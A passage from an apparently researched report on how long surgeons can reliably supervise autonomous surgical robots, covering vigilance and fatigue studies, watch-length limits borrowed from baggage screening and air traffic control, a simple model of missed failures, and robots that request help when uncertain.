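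| Nine volunteers in each setting | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 70% |
| Average clicks on the interface | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Perceived impact of decisions (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Rise in rated workload since training | 16.6 | 7.6 |

The volunteers with the robot took the task more seriously and inspected the images more, but they did not judge the alignments reliably better. If the same holds for surgeons, high stakes will not make a hard-to-see fault easier for a supervisor to detect. However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful improvement, and each volunteer judged only six cases in the main session. They also made a decision on every case, as mammogram readers do, and did not have to sit through a long uneventful stretch.

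In the related experiment with explainable AI, five engineers judged alignments with and without advice from software. Weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, their accuracy was 55% alone, 71% with the software's verdict and 68% with both the verdict and an explanation. The software alone was right 76% of the time. When it was wrong, the engineers struggled to overrule it. A robot that displays high confidence in a bad stitch could similarly discourage a surgeon from overruling it, although a study of five engineers is very weak evidence of what surgeons would do.

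The evidence on fixing a malfunction is better. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) gave 31 surgical residents and senior surgeons simulated faults of a da Vinci robot to resolve. Those with a checklist resolved the third fault 43% faster than those without. The trial was randomised, but the participants had not been supervising an autonomous task.

Neither these experiments nor the trials of suturing robots measured how takeover changes with time on watch.

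### An experiment that would measure it

Surgeons would sit at a console and supervise a robot closing a wound in a model. The robot could replay recorded movements so that every surgeon would see the same stitches and the same fault. Some surgeons would watch for 5 minutes before the fault, others for 20 or 45, and a comparison group would sew by hand for the same lengths of time. The fault would be either a loose stitch or an instrument heading for a model vessel. Half the surgeons would get an alarm.

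*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a partial model in its description of a study of people supervising AI programming tools. The study uses silent failures to test whether people start checking unprompted, and visible failures to see how they respond when the need is obvious. The researchers record gaze, bodily signals and repeated self-reports along with the outcome. In a surgical version, an eye tracker could show when the surgeon first looked at the fault, and the console could log the stop and the first movement of the handles. Straight after the stop, the screen could go blank while the surgeon said where the needle and thread were. An independent surgeon who did not know how long the participant had been watching would grade the repair.

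The recording should also contain harmless oddities, such as a stitch at an unusual but acceptable angle. Stopping the robot for one of these would count as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is needed to tell whether surgeons who let a real fault pass failed to recognise it or were reluctant to intervene.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough surgeons. After one serious fault a surgeon will expect another, so each participant can give only one clean result. If long watching lowered the share of surgeons who caught a silent fault from 90% to 70%, researchers would need about 60 surgeons in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing three watching times would require about 180 surgeons, and adding the alarm or the comparison group would require more. Measuring how fast surgeons notice the fault, rather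 than whether they notice it, could reduce the number needed, but a surgeon who never notices has no reaction time to record.

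## Whether autonomy relieves fatigue or lowers readiness

In trials on surgical simulators, robots that took over part of a surgeon's work made operations feel easier and go faster, but the surgeon kept operating. Drivers who could hand the whole task to an automated car felt no less tired, and they reacted more slowly in an emergency afterwards. The evidence that autonomy lowers readiness comes mostly from students driving simulated cars or running simulated machinery.

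### The case for relief

Wong and Crowe (2024), in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery*, report that fatigue typically sets in as an operation approaches four hours, with mental exhaustion, irritability and poorer judgement. They describe an experiment in which 15 surgeons did exercises on a robotic simulator. Their performance was clearly worse after two hours and kept falling until the exercises ended four hours later.

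A robot could take away some of that work. Krieger expects this, as do Nagy and Haidegger. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) lists offloading "mundane or repetitive tasks" among the promises of automation. The argument is that every routine stitch takes a little effort and concentration, so a surgeon who hands over the stitches has more left for the next difficult step. This is most persuasive for the end of a long operation, when the surgeon is most tired and the remaining work is mostly closing.

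Battaglia and colleagues, however, favour robots that understand and support the surgeon's behaviour over robots that work alone. They found no study of how partial or full autonomy affects patients' outcomes.

The saving may also be small for an expert, because routine sewing takes little thought. STITCH 2.0 would save at most a minute of sewing for every ten minutes of watching. Wong and Crowe describe a study in which experienced surgeons made fewer errors as their mental workload rose, while novices made more. This is only an association, but it suggests that a lower workload is not always better for an expert.

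### Relief measured while the surgeon keeps operating

The clearest measurements of relief come from robotic suction, which clears blood from the surgeon's view. An assistant at the bedside usually does the suctioning. A surgeon at a console can also do it with a third robot arm, but has to let go of the other instruments first.

In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to sew a running stitch on a simulator that occasionally bled. In one condition, they pressed a pedal to switch between the sewing instruments and the suction tool. In the other, software moved the suction tool when the person's brain activity and eye movements suggested a high mental load.

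| Average of ten users | Suction by the user | Suction by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 s | 334 s |
| Rated workload (out of 60) | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Time the two sewing arms stood idle | 48% and 55% | 21% and 37% |
| Tool switches | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Workload index from brain and eye signals | 0.585 | 0.527 |

Users rated the work as easier on all six scales of the questionnaire, including effort and frustration. The index from brain and eye signals also fell, but not reliably, so there is stronger evidence that the work felt easier than that users' brains were working less hard.

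The robot relieved these users by removing interruptions and keeping them busier with their main task, so their sewing instruments were idle for much less of the time. A robot that does the sewing instead leaves the surgeon's hands with nothing to do. The comparison also slightly overstates the robot's benefit, since in most operations the surgeon would not have been doing the suction.

Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, tested workload-triggered suction with nine new surgical trainees. The trainees performed better with it and reported a lower workload, which their gaze and brain activity also suggested.

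Other robotic assistants have had similar effects. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* covers 32 studies, about 70% of them on robots that steer the camera. In one, ten people using a camera that adapted to the stage of the task finished about 25% sooner than with the standard set-up and reported less workload. In another, a robot that took over the handling of the needle at the right moment cut suturing time by 20%. These were all tests on simulators, models or animal tissue. The reviewers excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers didn't measure the effect on the surgeon.

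How much a robot relieves a surgeon's fatigue probably depends on which part of the work it takes over. In one simulation from the review, people shared a cutting task with software and rated steering the cautery tool as twice as demanding as holding the tissue. People who argue that autonomy relieves fatigue usually propose giving the robot the dull work, which may be the least demanding part.

All the participants were operating while the robot helped. The suction trials lasted only minutes, and the researchers measured workload instead of tiredness or alertness. The results are good evidence that help with a distracting side task makes surgery easier, but they don't show whether ten minutes of watching a robot sew would refresh a surgeon.

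### What happens when highly automated systems fail

The best-known evidence for lowered readiness is a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. The more the machine did, the better performance was while it worked, but the worse people coped when it failed. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), a later reply to critics by three of the same researchers, defends the analysis.

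The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from manual work up to the most automated, then correlated each measure with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation raised the measure, and −1 means that every step lowered it.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
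| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The case that autonomy relieves fatigue depends on the fall in workload, which was the weakest of the four trends and narrowly missed statistical significance. In two of the twelve experiments, workload rose strongly with more automation.

The trade-off was much sharper when the machine went from presenting or interpreting information to choosing what to do. Across that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A robot that places its own stitches is well past the boundary. However, only six experiments compared machines on both sides of it, and some of those did not measure both kinds of performance.

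One of the 18 experiments is closer to surgery than the rest. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm with different kinds of automated help. With more automation, people did routine work better and reported less workload, but their situation awareness fell. This loss of awareness was the strongest in the analysis.

The correlations show the direction of each effect but not its size, because the analysts recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. The experiments compared degrees of automation rather than lengths of time spent watching. If the pattern holds in surgery, even a fresh surgeon would find it harder to take over from a more autonomous robot, and passive fatigue would add to the difficulty.

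### The dispute over real operators

The main critics are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. They then tested the idea by having licensed nuclear power crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse.

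Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. It guided the crews through a procedure after a valve in the plant broke. A system that helps people manage faults may well improve their response to a broken valve. They add that the awareness test had crews identify which readings mattered rather than report their values, and that the crews reported feeling less involved as automation increased. With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference.

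The distinction between a broken valve and broken automation also matters in surgery. If a vessel starts to bleed beside the wound while the robot is sewing correctly, a surgeon who is free of the sewing might notice and respond sooner. But if the robot misplaces a stitch, the surgeon has to detect the error and then take over from the robot, and automation could make that response worse.

Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and call the question open. Surgeons have more in common with trained nuclear crews than with students, so the correlations are a poor basis for predicting how much worse a surgeon would do. But the nuclear experiment didn't include errors by the automation, so it offers little reassurance about a robot's own errors.

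### Drivers who could choose when to automate

The drivers in the experiments by Saxby and colleagues had no choice about automation. People who can decide when to use it, as Krieger's tired surgeon would, might manage their fatigue better.

*Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012) tested this on a monotonous 35-minute drive. One group could switch on full automation when they wanted, and the other drove by hand throughout. Nobody had automation for the last five minutes, when the drivers had to respond to an emergency.

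Having the option to use automation did not reduce drivers' fatigue or stress. Drivers who were tired at the start were more likely to use the automation, and using it increased their distress, especially if they were prone to fatigue. In the emergency, the group that had been offered automation was slower to start steering.

The distress result is hard to interpret because the drivers who chose automation were already more tired. The slower steering is better evidence, since the experimenters decided which drivers had the option. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that optional automation may be distracting, so passive fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

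If surgeons behave like these drivers, the ones who hand the stitching over to the robot will tend to be the most tired. A hospital that let surgeons choose would then have its least alert surgeons supervising robots most often.

### Resting, watching and sharing the work

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different jobs as the same. While the robot works, the surgeon may be free to rest, may have to watch it throughout, or may carry on with part of the operation.

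If a second surgeon watches the robot, the first can leave the console and rest. This should relieve active fatigue, but the resting surgeon loses track of the operation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, reports that drivers of automated cars who turn to other tasks have worse situation awareness than they do in manual driving. The first surgeon would need a proper briefing before resuming, and the second would take on the passive fatigue that comes with watching. Both surgeons could rest only if the robot reliably signalled its own failures, which present robots do not do.

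Supervised autonomy now requires surgeons to watch throughout, so they can rest their hands but not their attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe mixed findings from cars that the driver must keep monitoring. Some studies found that the automation led to suboptimal mental workload, and others that it was about as demanding as driving by hand. Neither finding suggests that monitoring is restful. Together with drivers' slower reactions after automation, these findings make lowered readiness more likely than relief from fatigue, particularly for silent failures.

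Software that points out what to look at might help, but people can come to depend on it. In an air traffic control simulation reported in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants seem to have relied too heavily on highlighting to find possible conflicts. They were worse at noticing that the more advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too. A surgical display could have the same problem if its highlights came from the software that guides the needle.

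The evidence that autonomy relieves fatigue is strongest when the surgeon keeps part of the work, as in all the suction and camera trials. Sharing the work may also keep people alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who still decided when to release the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than those whose system was fully automated. Returning control to the surgeon at intervals would turn some of the watching into shared work.

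Sharing the work with a machine does not always make it feel easier, however. Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig tested a surgical drill that stops itself near delicate structures. Fourteen medical students and new doctors hollowed out the bone behind the ear of a model skull, both with and without the self-stopping feature. Three damaged a large vein when working unaided, and none did with the feature on. But the assisted operation took 100 minutes instead of 64, and participants rated its workload at 13.5 out of 20, compared with 9.3 unaided. The drill often stopped unnecessarily, for instance when the tracking camera could no longer detect it.

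Their heart rate rose less with the self-stopping drill, in contrast to their ratings. Seven experienced surgeons who later tried the system also showed less bodily effort but rated their workload higher. In Barragan's trial, the ratings improved but the bodily measure barely changed. A claim that a robot "reduces workload" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on what the researchers measured.

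### The surgeon who is already tired

Handing over the closure after a long operation may suit a tired surgeon less well than it seems to, though it is the most attractive use of a suturing robot. Wong and Crowe cite a meta-analysis and other studies in which fatigue impaired thinking more than hand skills. The robot takes over the sewing but leaves the surgeon to notice problems and make judgments, the work that fatigue impairs more.

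No experiment has tested surgeons in this position, but two groups of psychologists have tested sleepy students supervising a simulated life-support system. In Berlin, 32 engineering students ran the system once by day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. An automated aid diagnosed faults for all of them and, for half, also carried out the repair once they agreed.

While the aid worked, students with the more automated version dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day. When they had to work without it at the end of the session, they had considerably more trouble at night than by day. Students whose aid only gave a diagnosis did not have this extra trouble at night. High automation thus helped tired people maintain their routine performance but made it harder for them to return to manual work.

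The sleepy students were also more careful. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day accepted it, and one of the 16 who saw it at night did.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues followed this up by testing students at five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without keeping them awake all night. The early group again checked the system more often, but the extra checking did not reliably help. The share of correct repairs fell from 89% when the aid was right to 17% the first time it was wrong.

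In a separate test, the students did several tasks at once. When the main tracking task was hard, they noticed 85% of red warning lights in the afternoon but only 64% in the early morning. Tired people may be good at checks they have decided to make and poor at noticing something they were not looking for. The sleepy students could keep busy by clicking through a list of readings, but a surgeon watching a robot sew has no such list and has to notice a loose thread without a prompt.

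These students were tired from lack of sleep or the time of day, not from four hours of operating. Active fatigue might respond better than sleepiness to a period of watching. The driving evidence is discouraging for a surgeon who has been up all night, since the sleep-deprived drivers tested by Vogelpohl and colleagues were slower to take over control than rested ones.

Without the robot, a tired surgeon would often have to sew by hand, and the simulator experiment with 15 surgeons suggests that fatigue impairs sewing too. A reliable robot could be the safer choice for a simple closure, even if its supervisor is less alert, because most faults stay visible and do their harm slowly. The case for handing over dissection near a vessel is much weaker, because a tired surgeon would have to react within a second or two to a danger that may trigger no alarm.

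### Results that would change this judgement

The most useful experiment would first tire surgeons with three hours of simulated operating. Some would then watch a robot close the wound, some would sew it themselves, and some would rest while a colleague watched the robot. Afterward, all of them would have to deal with a sudden bleed.

If the surgeons who watched responded as well as those who rested, and better than those who sutured, watching would count as rest. If they responded more slowly than those who sutured, the harm seen in drivers would have appeared in surgeons too. Asking the surgeons how tired they felt would not answer the question, because how tired drivers felt has not matched how they reacted.

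If a trial with silent faults found that surgeons who only watched caught as many misplaced stitches as surgeons who shared the sewing with the robot, there would be less reason to keep the surgeon's hands busy. The lumberjack effect needs a similar test on professionals, in which the automation itself makes the mistake. If experienced crews recovered equally well at every degree of automation, the 2014 analysis would have little bearing on surgeons.

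## How long one surgeon can be expected to watch

No study appears to have set a limit on how long a surgeon can safely supervise an autonomous robot. The trials in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* compared workload, completion time and confidence with and without a robot's help, so they can't show when a surgeon should stop watching. Wong and Crowe describe surgeons who did worse on a simulator after two hours, which is the closest surgical figure, but those surgeons were operating throughout, so their decline probably reflects active fatigue. For now, any limit has to be based on evidence from drivers, laboratory volunteers and occupations that already restrict how long people watch.

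### When performance starts to fall

Psychologists have measured how quickly detection, engagement and takeover performance decline, but in separate studies with different people and tasks. Studies of airport baggage screeners are also useful because screeners look for rare threats as their job. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial with screeners and reviews earlier studies of the same work. None of the participants in the table below were surgeons.

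| Measure | Watchers | First fall | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Students in an automated car (Saxby and colleagues) | Within 10 min | Slower fall up to 50 min |
| Alertness | Rested drivers in an automated car (Vogelpohl and colleagues) | 10 to 15 min | About level from 35 to 55 min |
| Detection | Young drivers watching for hazards in fog (Greenlee and colleagues) | 10 to 20 min | Most of the loss already over |
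| Detection | Volunteers watching a clock (Mackworth) | Second half-hour | Nearly level up to 2 h |
| Detection | Baggage screeners, busy periods (Meuter and Lacherez) | By 20 min | Steeper fall up to 30 min |
| Detection | Baggage screeners, average or quiet periods (Buser and colleagues) | None within 60 min | – |
| Takeover quality | Drivers with a monotonous task (Jarosch and colleagues) | Between 25 and 50 min | Not tested |
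| Takeover time and steering | Drivers watching a film (Bourrelly and colleagues) | Between 10 and 60 min | Not tested |

Engagement tends to fall first. The takeover times are imprecise because researchers tested drivers at only a few fixed points. Some of the harm may come sooner than the table suggests, since drivers in Saxby's study braked late after automated stretches of only 10 or 30 minutes.

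The detection rate often falls, then levels off within the first hour. Among drivers, the levelling of alertness may not be real, because the later averages leave out those who tired soonest.

Autonomous phases of surgery are currently much shorter than the 50 or 60 minutes after which drivers were clearly worse at taking over. The robot built by Yee and colleagues controlled the instruments for just over a minute in total across its three completed operations. But a ten-minute row of stitches, or twelve minutes of cutting round a kidney tumour, is long enough for engagement to drop.

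Surgeons could have to watch for longer when a wound needs more stitches. At STITCH 2.0's pace, 18 stitches would take half an hour. Some engineers are also working on autonomy that lasts for a whole operation. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes the autonomy achieved so far in live animals as "episodic" subtasks in short windows, and focuses instead on a continuous job, steering the camera. The surgeon would keep operating while the robot steered, so an hour of autonomy would not mean an hour of passive watching. A limit on watching should therefore count the minutes since the surgeon last did some of the work, rather than the minutes the robot has been running.

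### The 20-minute limit for baggage screeners

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long airport staff may review X-ray images of cabin baggage. Screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. They needn't rest during that time, and many move to another post at the checkpoint. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

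The 20-minute figure for baggage screening seems to come mainly from experiments like Mackworth's. Citing an airport security expert, Buser and colleagues trace it to vigilance research, in which performance often fell after about 15 minutes, rather than to research on X-ray images. In an earlier experiment, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect simulated images for an hour. Performance did not fall, with or without a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, though screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

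Data from working airports are more mixed. Many airports use software that plants images of weapons and bombs in pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Using these records, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found that screeners inspecting more than 5.4 bags a minute caught 94% of the planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates, detection held steady.

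Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted images seen by 1,482 screeners, nearly all within sessions of about 20 minutes. Detection fell slightly during a session, and fell faster when screeners were busy. Working in a quiet room away from passengers raised detection by about one percentage point but did not slow the decline.

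The four-month trial tested the limit by letting 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups caught almost the same share of planted threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. During the long sessions, detection fell only when bags came fast. Fifteen of the screeners later said, on average, that the longer sessions became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session would last 32. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

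The trial probably makes long watches look safer than they would be for a surgeon. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results from late in the hour come from people who were willing to continue. They also made a decision on every bag and came across a planted threat about every six minutes, with immediate feedback, whereas a surgeon watching a good robot might see no fault in an hour.

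Buser and colleagues also take their results as evidence against underload, since detection held up best when there was least to inspect. But their screeners inspected about seven bags a minute on average, so even their slow periods would be very busy by the standards of a surgeon supervising STITCH 2.0.

### The two-hour limit for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers may work for much longer without a break. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021) recommends a maximum of two hours, with breaks totalling at least 30 minutes. The maximum falls to an hour and a half for controllers who start work before six in the morning. A duty period should normally last no more than 10 hours. In the US, *14 C.F.R. § 65.47* also limits tower controllers to 10 consecutive hours, except in an emergency, but sets no maximum for work without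 a break.

When workload is low and traffic comes in bursts, the British maximum rises to four hours, followed by an hour's break. Like the baggage rule, this treats quiet periods as partial rest. But research on passive fatigue suggests that quiet periods can make people less alert if they still have to watch.

Evidence from air traffic controllers is similar. The *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024), commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, measured fatigue across 2,416 work sessions and found that it reached a critical level in 5.6% of duty periods. Each additional hour without a break raised that risk by 33%, and monotonous traffic raised it by 120%. If both increases apply to the 5.6% baseline, an extra hour would bring the risk to about 7.4%, and monotony would bring it to about 12%. The study did not measure how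 often controllers missed a conflict between aircraft.

The limits on air traffic controllers' working time rest largely on custom. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Policy on Fatigue and Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021) traces the British scheme to concern that controllers were working excessive hours and that some shift patterns could cause fatigue. European Union rules require each air traffic service to set its own maximum time without a break but don't give a figure. EASA's *Action Plan on ATCO Fatigue* (2024) explains that there was no consensus on a figure when the rules were drawn up.

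In practice, air traffic controllers' maximum time on watch averages 90 minutes in the centres that control aircraft between airports and 154 minutes in airport towers, with wide variation. The researchers could not determine an absolute safety limit, so they recommended these averages as benchmarks, reasoning reasonably that critical fatigue was uncommon under existing practice.

Air traffic controllers also spend much of their time giving instructions to pilots, so two hours of their work is a poor guide to two hours of silent watching. The baggage-screening rule is the closer precedent for surgery.

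### A simple model of missed failures

How much a time limit would achieve depends on how often the robot fails and how likely the surgeon is to miss a failure at each point in the watch. Multiplying the two for each minute and adding up the minutes gives

expected missed failures = sum over the watch of (failure rate per minute × miss probability in that minute).

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot fails once every 50 minutes and a fresh surgeon misses 10% of failures. Suppose also that the miss rate rises steadily to 25% over the first 30 minutes and then stays there.

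In the first half-hour, the average miss probability is 17.5%, so the expected number of missed failures is 30 ÷ 50 × 0.175 = 0.105. In the second half-hour, the expected number is 30 ÷ 50 × 0.25 = 0.15. The total for the hour is 0.255, or about one missed failure in every four such watches.

| Arrangement for one hour of autonomous work | Expected missed failures |
|---|---|
| One surgeon watches for 60 minutes | 0.255 |
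| Two fresh surgeons watch for 30 minutes each | 0.21 |
| Three fresh surgeons watch for 20 minutes each | 0.18 |
| One surgeon watches a robot that fails half as often | 0.13 |
| One surgeon watches a robot that flags 80% of its failures, and catches all of those | 0.05 |

Changing surgeons after half an hour prevents 18% of the missed failures, while having the robot flag its failures prevents 80%. Even a surgeon who never tired would miss 0.12 failures an hour, almost as many as a tiring surgeon whose robot fails half as often. Under these assumptions, the length of the watch matters less than how often the robot fails and whether it flags its failures.

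Time on task matters even less in phases as short as those current robots perform. Over a ten-minute row of stitches, the model gives 0.025 missed failures, and time on task accounts for only 0.005 of them.

### Changing the assumptions

A steeper decline in detection makes a time limit more useful. If misses rose from 10% to 60% over the first half-hour, one surgeon would miss an average of 0.57 failures in an hour, and two surgeons watching for half an hour each would miss 0.42 in total. Changing surgeons would prevent only about a quarter of the misses, while halving the failure rate would still prevent half.

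The timing of the decline matters more. Suppose a surgeon misses 10% of failures for the first half-hour, and the share then climbs steadily to 60% by the end of the hour. One surgeon watching for the whole hour would miss 0.27 failures on average, while two surgeons watching for half an hour each would miss 0.12 between them, so changing surgeons would cut missed failures by slightly more than half. Surgery could follow a similar pattern, since drivers with a dull task took over well at 25 minutes and less well at 50. If instead misses rose from 10% to 25% within the first five minutes and stayed there, changing surgeons would hardly help (0.285 missed failures with a change, 0.293 without). The 747 pilots, whose minds wandered from the beginning, are closer to this case.

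Surgeons may also miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues implies that the share missed rises by about 30% each time targets become half as common, if every halving has the same effect. Halving the robot's failure rate would then leave 0.17 missed failures an hour, rather than the 0.13 expected if the share missed stayed the same. That is still fewer than with a change of surgeons at the half-hour. If the robot flagged 80% of its failures, silent ones would be five times rarer, and the surgeon would miss 0.09 an hour rather than 0.05.

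The figure for flagging is optimistic in another way, because it assumes that the surgeon deals with every flagged failure successfully. If the surgeon mishandled one in ten, that would add about 0.1 to the total and cancel much of the benefit. The 80% is also a guess. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* tested requests for help on a real surgical research robot, but notes that earlier work had mainly used simulated tasks and supervisors.

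Changing supervisors also has a drawback, because the new surgeon needs time to work out the state of the wound. In the original example, changing at the half-hour would bring no benefit if the new surgeon noticed nothing for the first two and a half minutes. The British rules for controllers allow up to 15 minutes for a handover before a shift without counting it as duty. A surgical team could pause the robot during the handover, which would take time but avoid the risk. Alternatively, if putting in a few stitches by hand were enough to restore attention, the same surgeon could do that and then resume watching, with no handover.

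The model counts every missed failure equally. A hospital would care much more about a cut vessel than a loose stitch, so it should do the calculation separately for each kind of failure.

### A provisional limit

About 20 minutes of continuous watching would be a defensible limit for now. By then, engagement and alertness have usually begun to fall and detection has worsened in several kinds of task, though drivers' ability to take over control has mostly not declined. The limit is a judgement based on other occupations, and no evidence suggests that a surgeon becomes unsafe as soon as it passes. A surgeon who reaches it should therefore keep watching until a safe point, such as the end of a stitch.

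After 20 minutes, the surgeon would operate by hand for a while or let a colleague take over watching. The baggage-screening rule suggests 10 minutes away from the task, but nobody knows whether that is enough for a surgeon. Two minutes of manual driving was too little to restore drivers' braking.

The limit should be shorter when the robot is working near a blood vessel, where a failure it doesn't flag could do harm within seconds. The limit could reasonably be 30 or 40 minutes for simple closure by a robot that reliably flags its failures. The British rule on early starts is a rough precedent for surgeons who are short of sleep. It cuts the permitted stretch by a quarter, which would reduce a 20-minute limit to 15 minutes.

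Surgeons should also be free to stop sooner, because a single limit will be too long for some of them, though needlessly short for others. In the baggage trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

With today's robots, a single autonomous phase would seldom last long enough to reach such a limit, so researchers have time to collect better evidence before long watches become routine.

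The most important missing figure is the share of failures that surgeons miss at each point in a watch. A robot's records could show how long the surgeon had been watching when each recorded failure occurred, but independent surgeons would have to review the video to find failures that nobody noticed.

If misses really rose from 10% to 25%, researchers would need about 100 failures that occurred while surgeons were fresh and 100 that occurred after surgeons had watched for more than half an hour to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one failure every 50 minutes, collecting them would take about 170 hours of watching. If misses stayed flat for an hour, hospitals could relax the 20-minute limit. If most of the rise came in the first few minutes, the limit would do little good, and hospitals would gain more from robots that fail less often or report their own failures.

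## Ways to keep a supervising surgeon ready, and what regulators ask for

A robot can request help when its confidence is low, the surgeon can keep some of the work, or the system can check that the surgeon is paying attention. Engineers have tested requests for help on a surgical robot handling real tissue. Most of the evidence for the other measures comes from pilots, drivers and people searching images, and nobody has shown that any of them keeps a surgeon alert through a long autonomous phase. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether surgical robots can be sold in the country, published draft guidance on them in September 2026, but the draft excludes autonomous robots.

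### Robots that ask for help

A robot can measure its own uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task from the same examples but start from different random settings. The networks tend to disagree more when a situation is unlike those examples.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* describes an ensemble of five networks that pull a piece of tissue into a chosen shape. Each network compares the tissue's present shape with the goal and proposes a movement of the gripper. The robot makes the average of the five movements, and the software calculates how far the proposals differ:

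disagreement = average of (distance between each proposal and the average proposal)²

The amount of disagreement among the networks was a poor guide to whether the robot would succeed. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better guide, because the networks' proposals usually drew closer together when the attempt was going well. If the disagreement did not fall far enough, the robot signalled for a person to finish the task by remote control. The software made a similar calculation for the gripper rotations the networks proposed.

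In tests on chicken and beef, a research version of the da Vinci robot failed in 21 of 40 trials when it had no help.

| Signal that triggered a request | Failures caught | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Disagreement about rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

With requests based on position, the robot and the person together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. The request came after only one movement, which would give a surgeon time to look before taking over.

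The main drawback is false alarms, which would be a bigger problem with a robot that failed less often. Failures were common in these trials because they included unfamiliar tissue shapes and awkward grips. If only one attempt in a hundred failed and the position signal worked as well as it did here, the robot would make about nine necessary requests and 208 unnecessary ones in 1,000 attempts. The thresholds may also need resetting for each new task. When the robot worked alongside an arm that a person controlled, the position signal triggered seven requests in ten trials, six of them unnecessary. The rotation signal triggered only the necessary one.

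In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared a monitoring aid that gave many false alarms with one that missed many faults. The false alarms hurt people's overall performance more than the misses did.

The evidence for suturing is weaker. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of neural networks to insert a needle in a simulator. Each network starts with a random movement plan and refines it in steps until it resembles the roughly 100 demonstrations it learned from. If the networks disagree unusually strongly compared with normal runs, the software treats this as a reason to return control to the surgeon.

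The researchers dropped the needle, moved the camera or shifted the training pad, and disagreement rose in each of these tests. They don't report how often the system caught a problem or raised a false alarm. For each kind of disturbance, they applied the detector to the highest disagreement across all the runs, so readers can't tell from the results how many individual runs would have triggered an alert. In their example, the needle fell at step 8 and the software flagged it at step 30, perhaps because the robot's arm or the pad was hiding the needle. They let the robot carry on after each alert, so they did not test a handover.

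Empleo and colleagues added a second safeguard that does not depend on alerts or on the surgeon's attention. Once the needle is in the tissue, the software keeps the needle tip inside an egg-shaped region around the wound, which should prevent the robot from tearing the needle out. They have tested this only on a recorded movement, and someone would have to define the safe region for each wound.

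An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its networks make with confidence. The soft-tissue system checks for trouble only after the first movement, so it would probably not flag tissue that slipped later. A surgeon who relies on alerts may be looking away when one of these undetected failures happens.

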